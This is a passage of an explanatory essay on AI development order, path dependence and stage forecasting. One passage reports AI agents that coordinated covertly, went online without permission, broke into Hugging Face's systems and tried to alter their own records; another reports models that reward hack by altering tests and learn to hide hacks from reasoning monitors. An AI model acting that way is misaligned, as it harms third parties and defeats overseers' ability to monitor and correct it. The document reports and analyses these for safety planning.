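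Even the hardware loops don't need robots at the start, because people can do the physical work. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides an "industrial explosion" into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots without human help. In the third, machines assemble products atom by atom. Human workers would stand in for robots during the first phase, much as German banks stood in for the private wealth that had paid for Britain's factories. This would be temporary, because companies could multiply robots far faster than the human workforce can grow.

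Estimates of how fast such an economy could grow vary widely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would set. The American economy now doubles about every thirty years. Binder expects robots to spread once AI can do people's cognitive work, which reverses the order in the four-stage sequence.

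Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is plausibly because a second factory produces as much as the first even if nobody discovers anything new, whereas a software explosion depends on continued discoveries. If they are right, robots may affect how far an explosion goes more than whether it starts.

### Knowledge that comes from acting in the world

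Some researchers think embodiment is a prerequisite for an intelligence explosion. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, reports their argument that AGI must include a human grasp of space and movement. If so, AI can't start improving itself without human help until robots have caught up with people.

This conclusion depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must include physical skill, it can't come before robots, but a software explosion needs only an AI that can do AI research. The argument would be stronger if acting in the world taught an AI something it needed for research, such as an understanding of cause and effect. The evidence so far counts against this, since models without bodies have helped prove famous theorems, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them.

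The objection is much stronger outside AI research. An agent can change a piece of code, run it and measure the result, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science most, and would help less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

The paper's formula for research effort gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3, because labor makes up about 70% of research spending in US data. If the amount of thinking rises 1,000-fold while laboratories stay the same, research effort rises about 126-fold (1,000 to the power of 0.7). But the formula assumes that clever planning can always make up for some missing equipment. The gain could be far smaller in a field where it can't.

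### How much AI research AI can do

AI companies have automated a large part of their programming and a smaller part of their research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

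Such shares don't translate directly into speed. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem. Cheaper AI supplies more labor for the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI shrinks the share that only people can do. When research needs every task, a company with plenty of AI workers gains more from more capable AI than from cheaper AI.

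AI agents have also carried out research projects with little human help. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which he co-founded. One person managed nine AI agents and set some of the initial directions, and the agents did research on alignment, or how to make AI do what people intend. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI working by itself found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. But they report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

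It is less clear how well AI can decide which research is worth doing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. It also cites Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses both in AI's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing and in how it carried them out.

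Anthropic's own comparison is more favorable. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing the next step in a project may be easier than choosing the project itself, because the results so far provide clues.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the speed-up is already large enough for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured ability in points on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI's training methods adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those points must in turn roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

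The actual figure was probably lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave no speed-up at the start of that period, and they based the speed-up at the end on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

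Even 9% is probably too high, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the return may also have risen recently, which an average over the whole period might not show. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

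### What robots can do

Robots already do a lot of work in places that people have arranged for them. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and Sexton reports that Amazon had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses by 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis can handle public streets too, with occasional human help.

Homes are difficult in a different way, because each has its own layout and chores can go wrong in many unusual ways. Sexton's example is a robot that comes across precariously placed china. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, programs steered a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, and the winner scored 26% even with credit for partly finished work. That October, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, and planned to have its staff steer it remotely through chores it hadn't learned.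 Household robots have probably improved since then, but they started far behind AI systems that write code.

Progress in software would also help robots. Developers train them in simulated worlds, where a robot can practice a movement many times without breaking anything, so automated researchers could work on much of the problem. However, Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas where a computer can check the results, such as programming and mathematics, than in all areas. Robots might therefore lag for some time after a software explosion began.

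### Which orders remain possible

AI systems can already converse and act as agents, but it is unclear whether capable robots or an intelligence explosion will come next, or whether an explosion will happen at all. Robots could come first if a shortage of computing power or poor research judgment holds back automated research while robots keep improving. An explosion could come first if automated researchers learn to get more from small experiments.

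In *Import AI 458*, Clark predicted that two-legged robots would start doing useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028, and that AI would design its own successors that December. This forecast follows the four-stage order, but the two events are only eight months apart, and Clark didn't suggest that the second depended on the first. He also wrote there that AI might build its own successor within two years, "and possibly sooner", which could put it ahead of the robots.

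If an intelligence explosion happens in the next few years, it seems more likely to start with software than with robots. Automated research can spread through a company as soon as a new model is ready, while each robot has to be built in a factory. Even if a robot were useful on a building site in 2028, robots would be far from common in homes and workplaces. However, the evidence on computing power is too mixed for much confidence that software would come first.

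### Different safeguards for each order

A software-first explosion would begin inside a company, with models that the public had never used. The early signs would be in the company's own records of figures such as the share of research that AI does and how quickly training becomes more efficient. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report these figures and placing independent auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. They also propose preparing ways to pause particular research programs in data centers.

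They also propose isolating some automated research from outside networks. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Robots played no part, and rules for machines in homes or factories would not have helped.

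If robots came first, outsiders could see more of what was happening, because officials can count factories and inspect machines. They would also have years of accidents and job losses to learn from. The urgent safeguards would include safety standards for robots that work near people, protection against hijacking by hackers, and limits on military and police use. Governments would also have to watch countries that are behind in AI research, since Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if another country reached AGI first.

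The order also affects how easily people could stop an AI that had escaped control, or an owner who was misusing one. As long as power stations and chip factories need human workers, those workers can refuse to run them. If an intelligence explosion came before capable robots, this check would remain for a while, though events might move too fast for anyone to use it. If robots had already replaced the workers, a government would need another way to cut the power, one it had built while people still ran the plants.

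## Path dependence: how early choices limit later ones

Whether robots or automated research comes first would affect what people could do afterwards. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on earlier chance events and the order in which things happened. It can lead to lock-in, where switching away from an early choice has become too expensive or difficult, even if people starting over would choose differently.

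Neither is the same as inertia. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), an article skeptical of lock-in, grants that the past influences the future but sees little novelty in this, since some things are durable. A delivery company that keeps its old vans until they wear out shows inertia. When it replaces them, it will buy whatever is best at the time, regardless of what it owned before. But if a railway has an unusual gauge, or distance between its rails, each new stretch of track has to fit the existing track, so the gauge can outlast all the original rails.

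### How a small lead grows

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can determine which of two technologies wins when both improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half the buyers value technology A at 10 points more than B, and the other half value B at 10 points more than A. Buyers arrive in random order, and each sale of a technology adds one point to its value for everyone.

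At first all the buyers choose their own favorite, and the lead passes back and forth as it would in a long series of coin tosses. But once A is more than 10 sales ahead, even buyers who started out preferring B are better off with A, so everyone buys A from then on. One of the technologies eventually gets that far ahead, so lock-in is certain, but nobody can predict which one will win.

The winner may also be the worse of the two. B might have improved faster if many people had used it, but no buyer has a reason to accept a worse product today so that later buyers can have a better one. Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to undo the result. But the model depends on continued improvement. If both technologies soon stop getting better, neither may build a decisive advantage, and both can survive.

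An urn with one red ball and one black ball shows why early events matter most. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. The chance that the first three draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four. If that happens, the urn holds four red balls and one black, so red has an 80% share. Red's expected share then stays at 80% however many draws follow, because on average each draw adds red and black in the proportions already there. If the urn had started with 1,000 balls of each color, the same three draws would have raised red's share only from 50% to 50.07%.

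The 80% is an average over many possible futures. One urn might settle at 60% red and another at 95%, and red ends up in the minority in one case in 16. This simple urn is path-dependent but doesn't lock in, since black balls never stop appearing. Lock-in requires stronger feedback. For example, if the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of the number of balls of that color, four reds against one black give red a 16 in 17 chance on the next draw, and one color's share eventually approaches 100%.

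### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is QWERTY, the standard arrangement of letters on English keyboards. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built a typewriter in the 1860s. The metal arms that carried its letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling typewriters with other layouts and mechanisms that didn't jam.

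Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same keyboard. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. David concluded that the industry had standardized too early on "the wrong system".

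His evidence that it was wrong came from a layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments during the 1940s, typists who switched to it reportedly gained enough speed to recoup the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy's report was weak evidence because, according to the website engineerguy, Lieutenant August Dvorak wrote it himself. In a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. With further training, they improved less than a group who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters accused Strong of bias in turn, but later researchers have found no advantage or a gain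 of at most about 4%.

A 4% gain isn't worth much to someone who already knows QWERTY. A person who types for two hours a day would save less than five minutes, and would need over five years of working days to recover 100 hours of retraining. Even with a 20% gain, the low end of what Apple advertised in the 1980s, it would take more than a year.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also dispute that the layout was an accident. They report a count of how often two consecutive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have used neighboring typebars on an early Remington. In about 145,000 words, this would have happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Sholes had solved his jamming problem very well, but this doesn't explain why people kept his solution after newer machines no longer had the problem.

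The evidence from keyboard layouts supports path dependence, but it doesn't show that the early choices did much harm. French typists use the AZERTY layout and German typists use QWERTZ. Both have lasted for generations, though nobody has shown that either is the best layout for its language. Early events probably decided which layout each country got, and the differences in typing speed are too small to justify switching.

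Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that path dependence counts as a market failure only if people could have recognized the bad choice at the time and avoided it. That is a reasonable standard for judging markets but too strict for safety planning, because a mistake nobody could have foreseen can still hurt people.

### From submarines to power stations

Most of the world's nuclear power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine graphite with a cooling gas. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that although engineers considered light water inferior, it came to dominate largely because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it extensively.

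The Navy wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose a design cooled by pressurized water, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it adapted a naval design. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957 and produced 60 megawatts of electricity. Compactness mattered much less on land, but other designs now had to compete with pressurized-water reactors that already worked.

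Public money helped the new nuclear power industry grow. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the AEC accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after World War II and about 10% by the early 1960s. About 40% of the AEC's share went to power reactors, including some that were not light water reactors. The government also limited companies' liability for accidents. By 2005, this subsidy may have been worth as much as the AEC spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972.

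The manufacturers then sold plants at a loss to gain the kind of lead Arthur described. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped the plant would attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies together lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped making them.

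Gas-cooled reactors, which Britain and France both built, had seemed likely to win in Europe, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. But the United States offered European utilities financial help and enriched uranium for American designs, and France switched to light water in 1969.

It's harder to say how much the world lost. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". Canada's heavy-water reactors show that another design could succeed with steady government support. But Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used graphite. Nobody can know how good the alternatives would have become with as much money and practice as light water received.

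### Reactors that outgrew their safety case

Oyster Creek started a rush of orders for nuclear plants. The figures come from a history of the period published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in 1975.

| Year | Reactors sold in the US | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
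| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Reactor designs grew from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although nobody had operating experience with units much above 200. Before Oyster Creek produced any power in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. From 1965 to 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% and their caseload by about 600%.

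The larger size undermined the main argument for safety. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and it can melt if the cooling water escapes. Engineers were confident that the containment building around a small reactor would hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. But bigger cores produced more heat, and manufacturers hadn't enlarged the buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force accepted that a meltdown could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at close to full size.

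The AEC had been planning a reactor for such tests since the early 1960s. The project kept falling behind schedule, partly because the AEC moved money from light-water safety research to fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. The AEC's chairman called a working breeder "a priority national goal". In effect, the agency neglected the reactors people were building in favor of those it expected to come next. But Congress stopped funding the main breeder project in 1983, and light-water reactors still supply almost all US nuclear power.

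In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model reactor with a core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak before reaching the core. The model was a poor imitation of a real reactor, whose core was 144 inches long, but the result was unexpected. The Atomic Energy Commission at first tried to keep it quiet. In June 1971 the commission issued interim rules that limited how much heat a reactor could generate, which forced some plants to run below their intended power. It tightened the rules after long public hearings.

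In December 1978, the full test reactor finally simulated a major loss of coolant with a nuclear core, and the emergency cooling worked better than engineers had predicted. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. Regulators then required better training, clearer control-room instruments and new emergency plans.

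Much of this was due to haste, since enlarging any design fivefold without practice would have been risky. Lock-in limited the remedies because utilities already had dozens of large light-water plants under construction by the time the doubts became serious. Regulators could require more equipment and impose more rules, but they couldn't realistically ask for a different kind of reactor.

### The hardware lottery

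AI similarly depends on equipment that people designed for another purpose. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available computers and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind almost all of today's AI. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge numbers of simple calculations involved. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at them. In 2012 Google used 1,000 machines with ordinary processors to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, a team at Stanford trained a network of about the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

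This led to the feedback that Arthur's model describes. Researchers wrote software for the chips that worked, chipmakers designed new chips for the most popular methods, and both made those methods cheaper to use. An idea that needs a different kind of calculation now has to compete with methods that have benefited from decades of improvements. Hooker feared that it would become increasingly expensive for researchers to pursue ideas outside the mainstream.

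AI hardware is easier to replace than nuclear reactors. Companies buy new chips every few years, while a nuclear plant runs for forty years or more, and AI that writes code should make it easier to move software between kinds of chips. The hardware lottery is a reason to doubt that neural networks won on merit alone, and to doubt that other approaches to AI would have raised the same safety problems, but it does not show that neural networks were the wrong choice.

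### Whether models reason in readable text

Many leading models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, to look for signs of cheating or sabotage. This design came about because language models produce text and researchers found that they solve harder problems when they write down the intermediate steps, not because someone wanted them to be easy to supervise.

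The main alternative is for a model to reason in latent space, carrying forward the numbers it computes internally without turning them into words. This could be more efficient, because a word conveys far less than the thousands of numbers behind it, but people could not follow the reasoning just by reading it.

Training can also make written reasoning less useful even if the design doesn't change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, called reward hacks, earn a good score without doing the task properly. For instance, a model asked to fix a program might alter the test the program was failing.

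Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

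This was a small run and not part of any model Google sells, so the same mistake might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere. But OpenAI researchers had reported a similar result in March 2025, when a model they penalized for expressing an intention to cheat learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

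A model's written reasoning was never a complete record of how it reaches an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. The rate of such unfaithful reasoning reached 13% in one commercial model but was 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. A monitor that reads the text will therefore miss some things, but it can still catch a model that writes out a plan to cheat.

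Companies could become locked in to reasoning in readable text or to latent reasoning. The more monitoring tools and safety tests they build around readable text, the more they would lose by giving it up, and that lock-in would help safety. If latent reasoning became more capable first, engineers would tune chips and software for it, and returning to text might mean accepting a weaker model. Google's error was easy to reverse because a developer can discard a small run and start again from an earlier copy of the model. Such an error would be much harder to correct if nobody noticed it and developers trained later models on the output.

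### Changing the order of developments

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) suggests that the order of future developments "might be pretty malleable", whereas forecasters usually treat it as something to discover. The essay describes three trajectories and what people should prepare for on each.

| Trajectory | What comes first | What to work on now |
|---|---|---|
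| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement | Ways to automate safety research, and possibly a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | Agents speed up business and research in many fields, and an intelligence explosion comes later | Technical and legal rules for agents, and a healthy balance of power |
| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate | Plans for ambitious cooperation, and protection against AI that misleads its users |

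Unlike the four-stage sequence, this list doesn't assume a single order. It also shows the consequences of a wrong guess. Someone who expects the silent explosion would put off work on other changes, assuming superintelligent AI will be there to help with them. If the second trajectory happened instead, that person would be unprepared for mass unemployment and for governments that can't keep up with industry.

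Forethought considers the silent explosion unusually dangerous because the hardest problem would arrive in a world much like today's. It would prefer to have better tools for forecasting and cooperation first, so that people could use them to handle more powerful AI later. It also argues that early changes deserve attention because they are easier to predict and because more people, with more help from AI, will be available to work on later ones, but adds that some preparation for later changes still has to start early.

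The progress of automated research in 2026 is a reason to take the first trajectory seriously, even though AI already has more than modest effects outside the laboratories.

Differential technology development means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others. Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 as a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined it in 2022 by separating three kinds of helpful technology: those that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against its misuse, and those that replace it. For AI, these might be better monitoring of agents, automatic repair of software flaws, and narrow systems that do a job without a powerful general agent.

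Solar power shows that such a policy can work. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which made it worth building panels that were still too expensive to compete. Panels have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production, so five doublings cut the price by about two-thirds. German electricity customers paid for solar's early lead, much as the Navy had paid for light water's, but this time the government had picked the technology for its eventual use.

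### How much room competition leaves

A company that gives up an advantage for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. If latent reasoning made models much cheaper to run, a developer that insisted on readable text might go out of business before its example influenced others. Even an agreement among the leading companies might not last, since developers of open-weight models are only months behind. Arthur's model supports this objection, because each buyer in it makes a sensible choice and none of them can change the result.

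The objection is stronger against slowing a technology down than against speeding one up. A government that pays for software repair, or a foundation that pays for forecasting tools, doesn't need its rivals' consent. Some restraint also puts a company at little disadvantage. Google can avoid penalizing its models' written reasoning and still compete, at least while text remains a good way for models to reason.

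Large customers can change which designs are profitable. The US Navy was a single buyer, but its needs shaped civilian reactors around the world. Governments that buy AI for sensitive work could require models whose reasoning officials can inspect, and applying the requirement to every supplier would avoid putting any one of them at a disadvantage. The requirement would have more influence while companies were still choosing between designs than after one design had become dominant.

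The helpful and dangerous uses of AI often depend on the same general models. Money spent on an AI that makes forecasts may also produce an AI that is better at AI research, and so bring forward the intelligence explosion that the forecasts were meant to help people prepare for. Differential development, which advances helpful uses ahead of dangerous ones, works best where the two can be separated, as with tools for repairing hospital software or inspecting a model's internal workings.

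Planners can also choose the wrong technology to favor, which is a reason to prefer commitments they can undo. *Entrapment in large technology systems* draws this lesson from THORP, a British plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel. Parliament approved it in 1978, partly because officials expected breeder reactors to need the plutonium it would recover. Contracts and political promises had made the plant very hard to abandon by the time it began operating in 1994, the same year Britain shut down its last breeder reactor.

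## Forecasting by adding up stages

Forecasters who think in stages usually also want a date or a probability. They add up the time each stage should take to get the date, and multiply the chances of the stages to get the probability. Each calculation is right under certain conditions, but AI development often doesn't meet them.

### Adding up the years

Suppose a new technology needs three abilities, each of which takes four years to develop on average. Suppose also that the chance of success in any month stays the same however long the work has lasted, so each development time follows an exponential distribution. If developers can't start on one ability until they have the previous one, the technology takes 12 years on average.

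If they can work on all three at once, the technology arrives with the slowest. While three projects are running, the first success takes only a third of four years on average, because any of them might provide it. The next takes half of four years, and the last takes the full four:

```
in sequence:   4 + 4 + 4        = 12 years
all at once:   4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1  = 7.3 years
```

The chance of having all three abilities within five years is 13% if people work on them one after another and 36% if they work on them at the same time. If any one of the three is enough, the average wait is 16 months. So a forecaster who adds up the times for stages that people are pursuing together will expect the technology much too late.

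A forecast can also be too early if it assumes that several projects running side by side will take no longer than one. Each project takes four years on average, but it takes an average of 7.3 years for all three to finish, because any one of them can run late. The figure would be closer to four if one cause, such as a shortage of chips, tended to delay all the projects together.

Most real developments mix the two cases, and a dependency graph shows how to combine them. Each item's arrival date is the date its last prerequisite is ready plus the time the item itself takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that reliable software agents are two years away, that capable robots are six years away, and that automated AI research takes three years once there are reliable agents. The four-stage sequence adds all three figures and puts automated research 11 years away. In the graph, automated research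 needs agents but not robots, so it arrives after five years, a year before the robots.

### Multiplying the probabilities

If ten independent steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose that the steps have something in common. Perhaps AI turns out to be an easy problem, in which case every step is 95% likely, or a hard one, in which case every step is 25% likely. If the two cases are equally probable, each step still has a 60% chance when we consider it alone. But all ten now succeed about 30% of the time:

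```
½ × 0.95^10  +  ½ × 0.25^10  =  0.299 + 0.0000005  ≈  30%
```

The answer is fifty times higher because each success is evidence that the problem is easy. The second step is 80% likely to succeed if the first did, the third is 90% likely if the first two did, and each remaining step is 94% or 95% likely if all the earlier ones did. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the correct 30% only if the forecaster uses these conditional probabilities.

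### An estimate for 2043

The best-known use of this method in AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they divided the path to it into ten steps.

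| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
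| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The geometric mean of the steps' probabilities is 58%, so the calculation is close to the one with ten independent steps at 60%. For the product to be 10%, the geometric mean would need to be 79%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, had already warned against this kind of argument in early 2016, in *The multiple stage fallacy*. He thought it went wrong in three ways. People multiply the probabilities of the steps without estimating each one as if the earlier steps had succeeded, and even those who know they should do this rarely adjust their numbers enough. They treat one route to an outcome as the only route. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

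His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of clearing all six. When Trump had cleared four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. By then, everyone knew that Republican voters liked Trump more than Silver had assumed. Trump won the nomination, though this one case proves little, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

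Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the criticism. They conceded that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" but denied making two of the errors. They argued that their steps were general enough to cover most routes to AGI and that their probabilities were conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world, but would also face a higher risk of war and regulation.

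This answers the charge that they used the wrong formula, but it doesn't show that they adjusted their numbers enough. It is unknown how much computing power AGI needs, and that amount affects both the running costs and the number of chips required. If AGI can be run for $25 an hour, it probably needs fewer chips, so a 46% chance of building enough of them looks low. They also don't address the tendency to choose middling numbers, and six of their ten estimates lie between 40% and 70%.

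Readers can change the numbers to see which ones matter. Setting the probabilities for algorithms and fast learning to 100% still gives only 1.7%. Doing the same for running costs raises the answer to about 10%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the 16% for running costs, which relies on an estimate that the human brain performs at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly as many as 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Today's coding agents use a tiny fraction of that computing power per user. They can't do every job a person can, but their success suggests that the brain is a poor guide to how much computation skilled work requires.

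Even a correct estimate for 2043 would offer little reassurance about an intelligence explosion, which could happen without cheap robots or AI that costs less than $25 an hour. A company would pay far more than that for a system as good as its best researchers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning progress and thought the dangers of AGI were worth worrying about now.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had criticized, asked for more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. This is reasonable, because a few striking failures don't show how the method performs overall. The alternatives have faults too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse error, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each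 give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance of each is 3%, the combined chance is 26%.

### The milestones of *AI 2027*

The most influential stage forecast of recent years is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI might develop from 2025 until the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked at OpenAI, now leads the AI Futures Project, which maintains the forecasts behind the story.

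The scenario has four main milestones. A superhuman coder programs better than the best human engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher outperforms the best human researchers in all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better still, and artificial superintelligence has the same lead over humans at every intellectual task. A supplement to the scenario estimated how long it would take to get from each milestone to the next if people did the research without AI, and how much AI would speed up that research.

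| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research, compared with people alone | Time to the next milestone for people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

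The gaps add up to 118 years of human research, which the scenario fits into nine months. Research speeds up as AI improves, so a typical speed for the first gap is between 5 and 25 times the human pace, or about 11 times. At that speed, the gap's four years of human research take about four months. The second gap takes three months by the same calculation, and the third takes less than two. The scenario gets its dates by adding these durations, and each stage shortens the next. Halving every speed-up would double the total to eighteen months. The dates also depend on this feedback continuing, which requires the returns to research effort to stay high enough.

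A detailed story is a long list of steps, so it is bound to be wrong somewhere. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented AI 2027 as one of many possible futures. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would adopt the specific kind of goal they adopt in the story.

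### Criticisms of the timeline

Some of the doubts came from people who had worked on the forecast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline for superhuman coders, expected them to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

A physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the equations in June 2025. One version of the model assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles repeatedly, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the whole infinite series takes only 50:

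```
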